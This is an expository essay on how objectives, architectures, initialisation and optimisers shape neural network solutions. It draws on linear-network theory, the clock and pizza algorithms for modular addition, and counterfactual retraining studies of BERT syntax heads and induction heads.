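Suppose a network has to list the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each item has its own input unit, and each of 13 properties has an output unit. All four items grow. The two animals share four properties that the plants lack, such as moving and eating, and the two plants share four that the animals lack, such as having roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

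In this setting, gradient descent uses only the input-output correlations in the data, which are a table of which item has which property. Singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties, and its singular value measures how strongly the two patterns are linked.

One mode separates animals from plants. It gives the canary and the salmon a weight of ½ each, and the oak and the rose −½ each. For each property, we add the weights of the items that have it. The sum is 1 for each of the four animal properties, −1 for each of the four plant properties, ½ or −½ for each of the four properties that only one item has, and 0 for growing. The mode's strength is the length of the vector of these sums, √(4 + 4 + 4 × ¼) = 3. The mode that separates the canary from the salmon involves only flying and swimming, and has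 a strength of 1.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the modes, the modes don't interfere with one another. Each then behaves like a chain of two weights, p and q, whose product should reach the mode's strength s. Gradient descent changes them as follows:

change in p = learning rate × q × (s − pq)

change in q = learning rate × p × (s − pq)

The change in each weight depends on the size of the other. Learning is therefore very slow while both are small, speeds up as they grow, and slows down again as the product approaches s. If p and q start out equal, their product a follows an S-shaped curve:

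a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) ÷ (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting value of the product and τ, the time constant, is 1 divided by the learning rate. Setting a(t) to s/2 gives the time the mode takes to reach half its final height:

t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001, the four modes reach half height at these times:

| What the mode captures | Strength | Time to half height |
|---|---|---|
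| What all four items have in common | 3.61 | 1.14 τ |
| Animals against plants | 3 | 1.33 τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45 τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45 τ |

With a learning rate of 0.01, the network would be halfway to separating animals from plants after about 133 passes through the data, and halfway to separating the canary from the salmon after about 345.

The solution is exact only for the special starting weights. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that it also closely described linear networks with small random starting weights. A nonlinear network learned the same task in a similar way, but they warn that this similarity probably depends on the task.

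### Broad categories before fine ones

Children generally learn broad distinctions between categories before finer ones. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the linear network to explain how this could happen. When items fall into a hierarchy of categories, broad distinctions affect more properties, so their modes are stronger and the network learns them sooner. In the example, after two time constants, the mode that distinguishes animals from plants has reached 98% of its final height, while the mode that distinguishes the canary from the salmon has reached only 5%.

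At that point the network also mistakenly gives the salmon an output of 0.47 for "flies", close to the canary's 0.52, although it has never had an example of a flying salmon. It has learned that both are animals and that half of the animals fly, but hardly anything about which half. The output for the salmon falls back to zero as the weaker mode grows. Children, too, sometimes hold false beliefs that they can't have learned from direct experience, such as that worms have bones.

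In a network with a single layer of weights that start at zero, every mode reaches half its final value after 0.69 time constants, whatever its strength. Saxe and colleagues prove that such a network never makes the temporary mistakes. It can compute the same functions as the deeper network and is trained on the same data with the same objective, so the order of learning depends on the extra layer as well as on the hierarchy in the data.

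The theory matches children's development only qualitatively. People tend to learn words of intermediate generality, such as "bird", before "animal" or "robin", but in a simple hierarchy the theory always puts the broadest distinction first. Saxe and colleagues have to assume different statistics for the middle level to come first, with members of different middle-level categories tending to have opposite properties. As with the models of vision, the result shows only that gradual error correction in a layered network would be enough to produce the broad-to-fine order.

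### Large and small starting weights

The objective, the architecture and the data together still don't determine the finished network. In the earlier chain of two weights, with a target product of 3, weights of 1.73 and 1.73 solve the task, and so do 4.07 and 0.74, or 300 and 0.01. Under gradient descent with a small learning rate, p² − q² stays the same throughout training, so the starting weights determine which solution the network reaches. If both weights start at 0.03, they end at 1.73. If they start at 4 and 0, they end at 4.07 and 0.74, with almost all of the change in q.

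Full-sized networks show a similar contrast. Simon and colleagues describe two regimes of training. In the "lazy" regime, the weights and the hidden units' activity hardly change, but many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In the "rich" regime, the hidden units come to respond to useful features of the data. Small starting weights favour the rich regime, and scaling a network's output up or down can also switch it between regimes.

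To show this, Simon and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. With a multiplier of 30, the loss still fell, but the weights stayed almost where they had started. The features inside a lazy network like this come mostly from its random starting weights, so it would be a mistake to attribute its features to the objective.

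The size of the starting weights also affects how much two networks trained on the same data have in common. Saxe and colleagues compared networks by their similarity patterns, meaning which items produced similar activity in the hidden units. Networks that started from small random weights had different individual units but nearly identical similarity patterns, while networks that started from large weights differed in both. The similarity patterns match in the first case because, among the solutions with the smallest possible weights, the hidden activity can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which changes what each unit responds to but not the similarities between items.

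Researchers have found that patterns of similarity in the visual cortex are much the same across people, and between people and monkeys. Saxe and colleagues speculate that brains may also find solutions with small weights.

### Elephants in the hidden layer

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described all the solutions for a two-layer linear network. In most of them, the task barely constrains the hidden activity. For a task much like the one with the canary and the salmon, the researchers chose weights that solved it perfectly and arranged the hidden activity for the items, plotted as points, in the shape of an elephant. This is possible because the next layer can undo nearly any rearrangement that preserves the information it needs.

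They did something similar with a nonlinear network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave the same answer as before for every training image.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a network like the elephant example. Braun and colleagues studied which solutions exist, not which ones a learning rule would reach. In their digit network, the activity reflected the digits until they changed it. Their examples show how much the objective and the architecture leave undetermined. If ordinary networks don't look like this inside, something else about how they were trained must be responsible.

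One possible reason is robustness. Suppose each weight in the two-weight chain has small random errors with variance v. The expected squared error in the product is about (p² + q²) × v, which is 6v for the weights 1.73 and 1.73, but 17v for 4.07 and 0.74. Braun and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks: the data fully determine the pattern of similarity in the solutions that best withstand noise in the weights. Weight decay also favours these solutions. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not determine the pattern, because it depends only on the overall function. Good performance on new data does not determine it either.

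These results add to the doubts about comparing networks with brains. Braun and colleagues tried to predict one network's hidden activity from another's by linear regression, much as Yamins and colleagues did with the monkeys' cortex. The scores depended mainly on which kind of solution each network used, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Large networks may still be easier to compare. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that models with different architectures and training data develop more similar representations as they grow, though recent work finds that this depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

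### Two networks that draw the same skull

The elephants were built deliberately. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks found by different kinds of search. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's position as input and giving that pixel's colour as output, so the picture shows the network's response to every possible input.

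One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and a visitor chose the most interesting ones as parents. To produce the next generation, an evolutionary algorithm changed the weights of the networks that drew them and added units and connections. The process had no fixed goal, and visitors eventually arrived at a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train the same layered architecture, starting from new random weights, to draw the same skull.

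The two pictures look identical, but the networks are organised very differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas such changes in the trained network only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured", because separate parts handle the same regularity, and "entangled", because features that ought to be independent affect one another.

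This is strong evidence that behaviour doesn't determine internal organisation, since no test of the finished networks' outputs could tell them apart. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent, because the networks also differed in other ways. The Picbreeder network grew step by step from simpler ones, and people chose its ancestors for many different reasons, whereas the other network had a fixed architecture and target from the start. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect that other methods, including evolutionary ones, would also produce fractured networks when pursuing a single fixed objective, and that a more open-ended use of gradient descent might avoid fracturing.

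We don't yet know whether large language models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. That fits their hypothesis, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one pair of questions put to an old model.

### Changing only the optimiser

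For a cleaner test of the learning rule, researchers can hold everything else fixed, including the starting weights. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, did this with optimisers, the procedures that turn a gradient into a change of weights. Many of them follow the formula

new weights = old weights − learning rate × P × gradient

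In plain gradient descent, P has no effect. In AdamW, a widely used optimiser, P rescales the gradient of each weight separately. In Shampoo, P also accounts for how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. Pascanu and colleagues expected this to prevent changes that spread information over more of the network than necessary.

The researchers used three optimisers to train small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task, one version after another, with the pixels shuffled differently in each. All three optimisers started from the same weights, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten seeds. Networks trained with Shampoo retained more of their performance on the earlier versions. With 100 hidden units, their hidden activity also occupied fewer dimensions. The experiment applies counterfactual retraining to the learning rule, and changing the optimiser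 affected both the representation and the behaviour.

An optimiser can also favour networks with few large weights. Suppose P multiplies each weight's gradient by the size of that weight. With equal gradients, a weight of 1 moves 100 times as far as a weight of 0.01, so small weights tend to stay small. Engineers can later delete many of them with little loss of performance. Pascanu and colleagues point out that an existing method gets the same effect with a simple optimiser by changing how the network's weights are defined. So the same influence on training can count as part of the architecture or part of the learning rule, depending on how someone describes the training method.

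Pascanu and colleagues present their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method, and their networks were tiny. Some properties also persist when the optimiser changes. Lampinen and colleagues found that simple features generally dominated under various optimisers, partly because networks learned them first. When the researchers trained a network on the complicated feature first, the gap between the simple and complicated features narrowed. The order of learning had a lasting effect in these nonlinear networks, whereas in a linear network that starts from small weights it has no effect once every mode has reached full strength.

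### Working backwards to the learning rule

If learning rules leave traces, neuroscientists might be able to identify the brain's learning rule from recordings. In 2020 Nayebi and colleagues tested this idea on artificial networks, whose learning rules they knew. They trained many networks with several rules, then trained a classifier to identify the rule from summary statistics of the weights or the activity. The classifier could distinguish the rules, even in architectures it had not been trained on. When they simulated noisy recordings from only some of the units, activity measured over the course of learning was more useful than weights.

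In 2022 Portes, Schmid and Murray simulated a brain-machine interface, a device that lets an animal move a cursor with its brain activity. Because experimenters build it, they know exactly how activity affects the cursor. In the simulations, changes in activity during learning were enough to distinguish a learning rule that uses an internal estimate of this relationship from one that relies on trial and reward.

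In simulations, researchers can identify the learning rule if they can observe learning as it happens and choose from a short list of candidate rules, but the brain's rule may not be on that list. Braun and colleagues also doubt inferences from isolated changes in synapses or activity, because both can change a good deal while the network's function stays the same.

The two-weight chain shows why the finished network may not be enough to identify the learning rule. Gradient descent changes both weights, but another rule might change only q. If the weights start at 4 and 0, gradient descent ends at 4.07 and 0.74, and the other rule ends at 4 and 0.75, so measurement noise could hide which rule was used. If both weights start at 0.03, gradient descent ends at 1.73 and 1.73, while the other rule ends at 0.03 and 100. Gradient descent also produces the S-shaped curve, while the other rule produces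 a curve that is steepest at the start. How much the activity reveals about the learning rule therefore depends on the starting weights.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think results like these are the start of learning mechanics, and they point to five kinds of progress. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, as Saxe and colleagues did. They can also learn from what happens as networks become infinitely wide or deep, much as physicists derive the gas laws by assuming an infinite number of particles. Simple empirical laws describe quantities such as the loss of a large model. Theorists are separating the effects of settings such as width and learning rate. Some behaviour also recurs across very different architectures and kinds of data.

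The theory has already had practical uses. The best learning rate normally changes with a network's width, so engineers would have to search for it again for each model size. Theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates with width so that the best setting stays almost the same. Engineers can then find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

The programme aims mostly to describe average behaviour and coarse statistics, such as the loss or the typical size of a weight change. Simon and colleagues compare a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the world. Leaving out detail makes the goal more realistic, but the theory may not cover the particular feature or circuit that someone wants to explain.

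Linear networks can't compute most of the functions that make neural networks useful. Theorists can handle complicated functions of the data in very wide lazy networks, but those networks don't learn new features. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has a general, solvable model with both complicated functions and feature learning. There are partial results, such as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which uses modules built from linear networks to study networks with rectifiers. No theory can yet reliably predict how fast a large model's loss will fall as the model grows.

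Simon and colleagues see the study of circuits as complementary to a theory of training. Such a theory could define terms such as "feature" precisely, and explain when features should be sparse or correspond to directions in a network's activity. Circuit researchers find things for the theory to explain, such as the mechanisms in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where the same training recipe can lead to different algorithms.

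They also accept that learning mechanics will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". The linear network illustrates this. From the table of properties, the theory predicts that a mode of strength 3 will appear before a mode of strength 1, and roughly when. The calculation would be the same if the rows and columns had no labels, so someone who knows what the inputs and outputs stand for still has to recognise that the network has learned the difference between animals and plants.

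## Modular addition: one recipe, several algorithms

Modular addition, or clock arithmetic, adds two numbers, divides by a fixed number (the modulus) and keeps the remainder. On a clock the modulus is 12, so four hours after 10 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. A linear network can't learn this task because the total drops back to zero whenever it reaches the modulus, but small nonlinear networks can. The task is simple enough for theorists to derive parts of the solution from the training recipe, and for interpretability researchers to check those derivations by examining the trained networks.

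In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture used in today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and the network trained on 30% of them, about 3,800. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

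### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network added numbers by rotating around a circle. The method also works for a modulus of 7, where the answer to 5 + 4 is 2:

1. Turn each number into an angle. One step is a seventh of a circle, or 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4.
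2. Add the angles A and B with two identities from school trigonometry: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The result is (−0.22, 0.97), which is the angle 102.9°, or two steps.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and A + B. The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less.
4. Do the same with steps two or three times as large, and add up the scores.

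The size of the step, in sevenths of a circle, is the frequency.

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Using several frequencies matters more for a large modulus. With 113 numbers on the circle, frequency 1 alone would give the neighbours of the right answer a score of 0.998.

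The network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of them from its output made its predictions clearly worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3%.

The network soon got every training sum right by memorising the answers, but its accuracy on other sums stayed low until roughly the 10,000th pass through the data, when it climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400, and that the jump came when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some other pressure on the weights, their networks never made the jump. Memorising and rotating score equally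 well under the objective on the training data, but rotation needs smaller weights, so the learning rule favoured it.

### Deriving the waves from the recipe

Small weights alone don't explain why the network used waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) answered that question for a simpler network with one hidden layer, where each hidden unit squares its input. Squaring helps because (x + y)² contains the product xy, and rotation requires products.

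Morwani and colleagues' explanation uses the margin, which is the smallest gap, across all the sums, between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Larger weights would widen every gap, so they compare only networks with the same total size of weights. They proved that if the modulus n is prime, the network has at least 4(n − 1) hidden units, and the data are the whole addition table, then in every solution with the largest possible margin, each hidden unit uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one unit.

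The table for modulus 7 shows why every frequency appears. Frequency 1 alone has a margin of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. Dividing the same weight budget equally between frequencies 1 and 2 raises the margin to 0.80, and dividing it equally among all three raises it to 1.17. For any single frequency, the gaps between the right answer and the six wrong ones add up to 7, so no mixture can have a smallest gap above 7/6. Only an equal mixture of all three frequencies reaches that limit.

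The theorem identifies the networks with the largest margin but does not show that training finds them. The paper relies on an earlier result that the networks with the lowest possible loss approach the largest margin as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero. That result does not guarantee that gradient descent finds the lowest loss, but in Morwani and colleagues' experiments gradient descent came very close, and the trained weights matched the predicted waves. The proof also uses an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubes of the lengths of the units' weight vectors, but a network with ordinary rectifiers and an ordinary penalty learned similar waves.

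This is about as good as genetic explanations get. It starts from the training recipe, rules out other solutions that would also get every sum right, and specifies the form of the weights. But it is wrong about the number of frequencies in Nanda's transformer, which used five rather than all 56.

The number of frequencies a network learns depends on its architecture. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks with one hidden layer learn every frequency if each number has its own input unit. Networks that also learn an embedding for each number, or that have more layers, learn only a handful of frequencies, and the count grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

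McCracken and colleagues also proved that this many frequencies are enough. By their formula, for a modulus of 113, four frequencies chosen at random give at least an even chance that the right answer scores more than 0.4 above every other answer. For a modulus ten times as large, six frequencies give at least an even chance of a gap above 0.6. The proof explains why a few frequencies can be enough, but they say they don't know why adding an embedding makes the network stop at a few.

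### Which frequencies a network learns

There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, and for a prime modulus nothing in the recipe favors one frequency over another. Multiplying every number in the addition table by 3 leaves the table correct. With modulus 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 1 + 5 = 6. This change makes no difference to training, because the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, but it turns a wave of frequency 1 into a wave of frequency 3. If the network trains on the whole table, each frequency must therefore be equally likely, and only the random seed determines which ones it uses. When it trains on part of the table, the particular sums in the training data may also affect which frequencies it uses.

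*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives how the seed could do this. Early in training, the gradient pushes a unit's output weights at each frequency in proportion to the square of that frequency's strength in the unit's input weights. A frequency that starts twice as strong as another gets four times the push, so a random initial lead tends to grow.

The symmetry disappears when the modulus isn't prime. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, while a wave of frequency 1 takes all 66, and no relabelling turns one into the other. The training recipe can therefore favour some frequencies over others. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with this modulus and counted how often each frequency appeared. In all the architectures, frequencies that divide the numbers into exactly repeating groups appeared more often than others.

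A researcher can also break the symmetry by changing how the numbers are encoded. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how two-layer networks train from very small starting weights. The loss falls in steps, much as in deep linear networks. Most units stay close to zero while they slowly turn towards a useful direction, until one of them grows quickly and the loss drops. On modular addition, networks with squaring units learn the frequencies in order of their strength in the code for the numbers. If each number has its own input unit, every frequency is equally strong and the order is left to chance. If the frequencies differ in strength, the order can be predicted before training starts. The method approximates gradient descent, and the proof that the approximation becomes exact covers only one simpler kind of network.

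*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) applies the same idea to groups. A group is a set of actions that one can combine and undo, such as rotations of a clock hand or ways of shuffling a few cards. The experiments used uneven codes so that the network would acquire its features one after another.

### A family of solutions for other groups

Shuffles have an equivalent of frequencies. A representation of the group assigns a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for one shuffle followed by the other. Every finite group has a fixed list of basic representations, and for clock arithmetic these correspond to the frequencies.

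*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, proposed that networks learn some of a group's basic representations and use them to combine its elements. The possible representations were the same for every network, but the ones learned varied from run to run. If the proposal is right, the recipe determines a family of solutions, and the seed determines which of them a network learns. Morwani and colleagues provided a reason for the family by proving a version of their margin theorem for groups with real-valued representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies the training process itself for groups in general.

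Not everyone agrees about the family. McCracken and colleagues report that in 2024 Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found that they used cosets instead. Cosets are equal-sized sets that divide up a group's elements. For a modulus of 6, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets, and the numbers in each set have the same remainder when divided by 3. Two teams had described the algorithm of the same kind of network differently, which could mean that the networks differed or only that the descriptions did.

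### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls Nanda's algorithm for modular addition the clock and reports that similar networks often use a different one, which it calls the pizza.

The pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 is 2, and the average of the two points is (−0.56, −0.70), which lies at 231.4° and a distance of 0.90 from the centre. 1 + 1 is also 2, but its average lies at 51.4°, in the opposite direction from the centre. All pairs with the same answer have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. It can ignore which side of the centre the point is on by taking an absolute value, which two rectifiers can compute. The clock algorithm has to multiply, which a transformer can do with attention, the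 part that determines how much information flows from each symbol.

The score of each answer also differs:

pizza score = |cosine of half the angle between the two inputs| × clock score

The extra factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, which also makes 2. This is because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. This is another reason a pizza network needs several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite each other at one frequency can be close together at another.

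Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value, so that it couldn't multiply in this way. When they reduced each network's embeddings to three circles, the ordinary network still got every sum right, while the constant-attention network got 91.4%. When they kept a single circle, the constant-attention network failed completely for pairs at certain distances, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula accounted for 99% of the variation in this network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

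They then trained many networks with attention set at different points from constant to ordinary. Most of the circular networks used the pizza algorithm up to a certain point and the clock algorithm beyond it, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came closer to ordinary attention. So the architecture predicts the algorithm quite well away from the boundary, though some networks seemed to mix the two.

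Those results cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two kinds of transformer learn different algorithms. They looked at all the hidden units that share a frequency together, instead of one at a time. In the first hidden layer, each unit's input is approximately

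cos(angle of a + shift for a) + cos(angle of b + shift for b)

If the two shifts are equal in every unit, the whole group's activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle. Plotted for every pair of numbers, this activity fills a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the shifts are independent, the activity keeps the two angles separate and forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that under these conditions the activity can't form the single circle that the clock algorithm requires.

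They trained hundreds of networks and found that the shifts were nearly equal with either kind of attention. They also downloaded one of Zhong's clock networks and found that its activity formed a disc too, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. In both kinds of transformer, the units were most active when the two numbers were close together on the circle, which had been thought to indicate the pizza algorithm. Only a network that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, learned the torus.

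This is good evidence that the first hidden layer of the clock networks does not work as previously described. But Zhong and colleagues also measured a difference at the output, where the scores of one network depended strongly on the distance between the inputs and those of the other hardly did. That difference could still arise if later steps treat the same disc differently.

McCracken and colleagues argue for a more abstract kind of agreement, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and so on meet the first condition, and 10, 23, 36 and so on meet the second. Only 10 is on both lists. McCracken and colleagues think networks find sums in a similar way. In the table for modulus 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to the answers 1, 2 and 3, frequency 2 to 2, 5 and 6, and frequency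 3 to 0, 2 and 4. Any two of these sets share only the right answer, 2. The sets are not true cosets, since 7 is prime, so they call them approximate cosets and the method the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

Under this description, clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all run the same algorithm, and the coset circuits for shuffles may too. In support of it, the researchers could replace the units in a network with simple waves or sums of waves, across many settings, without reducing its accuracy. But the description is easy to satisfy. Any wave is positive over some run of neighbouring points, so a unit that computes a wave followed by a rectifier fits automatically, as McCracken and colleagues more or less acknowledge. The description does exclude some networks, such as one that looks up memorised sums. Zhong's networks without clean circles may still fit, because their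 embeddings could mix several waves even if each hidden unit uses only one.

McCracken and colleagues suggest that the earlier disagreement came from comparing networks at different levels of abstraction, and they place their answer at Marr's computational level. Their answer seems to fit better at the algorithmic level, since the computation is addition and narrowing down candidates is a way to do it. But Marr's scheme doesn't specify how much detail belongs in an algorithm. For example, suppose two cash registers both add digit by digit and carry, but one works in decimal and the other in binary. Whether they use the same algorithm depends on whether the number system counts as part of it.

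So whether the recipe determines the algorithm depends on what has to match:

| Two networks use the same algorithm if they share | Clock and pizza networks | Two seeds of one recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Waves that narrow down the candidates | Same | Usually the same |
| The shape of the activity in the first hidden layer | Same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | Usually the same |
| The effect of the distance between inputs on the scores | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues | Usually the same, away from the boundary |
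| The frequencies | Usually different | Usually different |

The right row depends on the question. The waves are enough to explain why networks generalise from 30% of the table, and the recipe largely explains the waves. But to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, we also need to know its algorithm and frequencies. A pizza network with a modulus of 59 will have most trouble with numbers that are 26 apart if it has only frequency 17 left, or 10 apart if it has only frequency 3 left. Zhong's pizza network had both frequencies, and nobody could have predicted them from its recipe.

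## Retraining language models to find why they have a structure

Counterfactual retraining, in which a language model is trained again with one part of its recipe changed, can show whether a structure depends on that part. This is possible even though nobody can derive what a language model will contain from its training recipe. Theorists can partly do that derivation for models trained on modular addition.

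Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who examine only finished models risk misunderstanding why a structure is there. For centuries, she writes, Europeans believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in her nest was a devout host welcoming an honoured guest. Anyone who knows how cuckoos evolved can see that the cuckoo has tricked her. A structure in a model may likewise be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never had a use. If the model fails when the structure is removed, that doesn't show that the structure was useful, because the removal puts the rest of the network in a situation it never met in training, and it may fail for that reason alone.

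She proposes that researchers repeat their analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. This takes little extra work, and it can show when a structure appeared and what came before it. She doesn't think every claim needs to be backed by the model's training history, since people knew long before Darwin that eyes are for seeing. She also accepts that establishing causes requires intervening in training, not just observing it. Researchers have since changed the objective and the data, and others had already changed the architecture.

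### Rewarding and suppressing attention to grammar

BERT learns by guessing hidden words. Some of its attention heads, the parts that fetch information from other words, specialise in grammar. If the hidden word is "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may fetch information from "ugly" and another from "builds". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) asked whether BERT needs this structure to learn grammar.

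During ordinary training, attention to grammatical neighbours appeared abruptly, and soon afterwards the model got much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. That order suggests that the ability depends on this attention pattern. But across runs with different random seeds, models with more of the pattern were not better at grammar.

They then added a term to the objective:

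loss = error on hidden words + λ × total attention between grammatical neighbours

The second term measures the strongest attention between each pair of grammatically linked words. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 training steps. In the grammar test, the model chooses which of two sentences is acceptable, so guessing would score 50%.

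| Attention to grammar | Error on hidden words | Grammar test | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

A model with an error of 1.77 typically gives the hidden word a probability of about 17%, and one with an error of 2.39 gives it about 9%. Rewarding the structure therefore made BERT much worse at its main task without improving its grammar.

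Suppressing the structure harmed the model's grammar. This probably wasn't just because the penalty made the model worse overall, since the model rewarded for the structure was even worse at predicting words but kept its grammar score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. Their averages support a weaker claim, since the suppressed model still scored 17 points above chance, and they acknowledge that it eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. The lack of correlation across seeds is less puzzling if, as they suggest, a model needs only a certain amount of the structure and gains nothing from more.

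The last row of the table is the most surprising. With the penalty on, the error fell sharply around 6,000 steps, earlier than in normal training, so the model had apparently found another strategy, which learning the grammatical one usually prevents. Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps gave a slightly better model than never applying it, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When the researchers lifted it much later, the grammatical structure never properly formed. The worst time to lift it was in the middle of the sharp fall. Two models with the same objective for most of their training can therefore differ because of their first few thousand steps.

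### Making induction heads easier to form

Attention heads also help a model repeat patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a text and the model reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely. In an ordinary transformer, this takes two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each token's representation. The second can then use that information to find a token that came after "Mrs".

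Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suspected that induction heads account for most of what they call in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict text better when more text precedes it. They measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4. This means the models went from giving a typical 500th token at most 1.16 times the probability of a typical 50th token to giving it about 1.5 times. Induction heads formed in the same period. The models also got worse at some predictions, as the hypothesis implies. For example, at the first mention of "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, they now wrongly predicted "Mrs Dursley".

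Models with only one layer never made the jump. They can't form induction heads either, but they differ from deeper models in many other ways. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. When a head searches the text, it compares what it is looking for with a "key" for each token. In the new architecture, each head used a mixture of two keys:

new key = s × key of this token + (1 − s) × key of the previous token

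Each head has its own s, a number between 0 and 1 that is learned in training. When s is one half, half of the key for "Dursley" comes from "Mrs", so a search for "Mrs" can find "Dursley" without help from another layer. One-layer models with these mixed keys did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than usual.

This shows that the jump depends on how easily a head can search by the previous token. It doesn't show that induction heads produce the in-context learning, since other mechanisms might also use the mixed keys. Olsson and colleagues tested that by removing the induction heads from small, already trained attention-only models, and almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They didn't run this test on their largest models, and they consider the retraining evidence weak for those.

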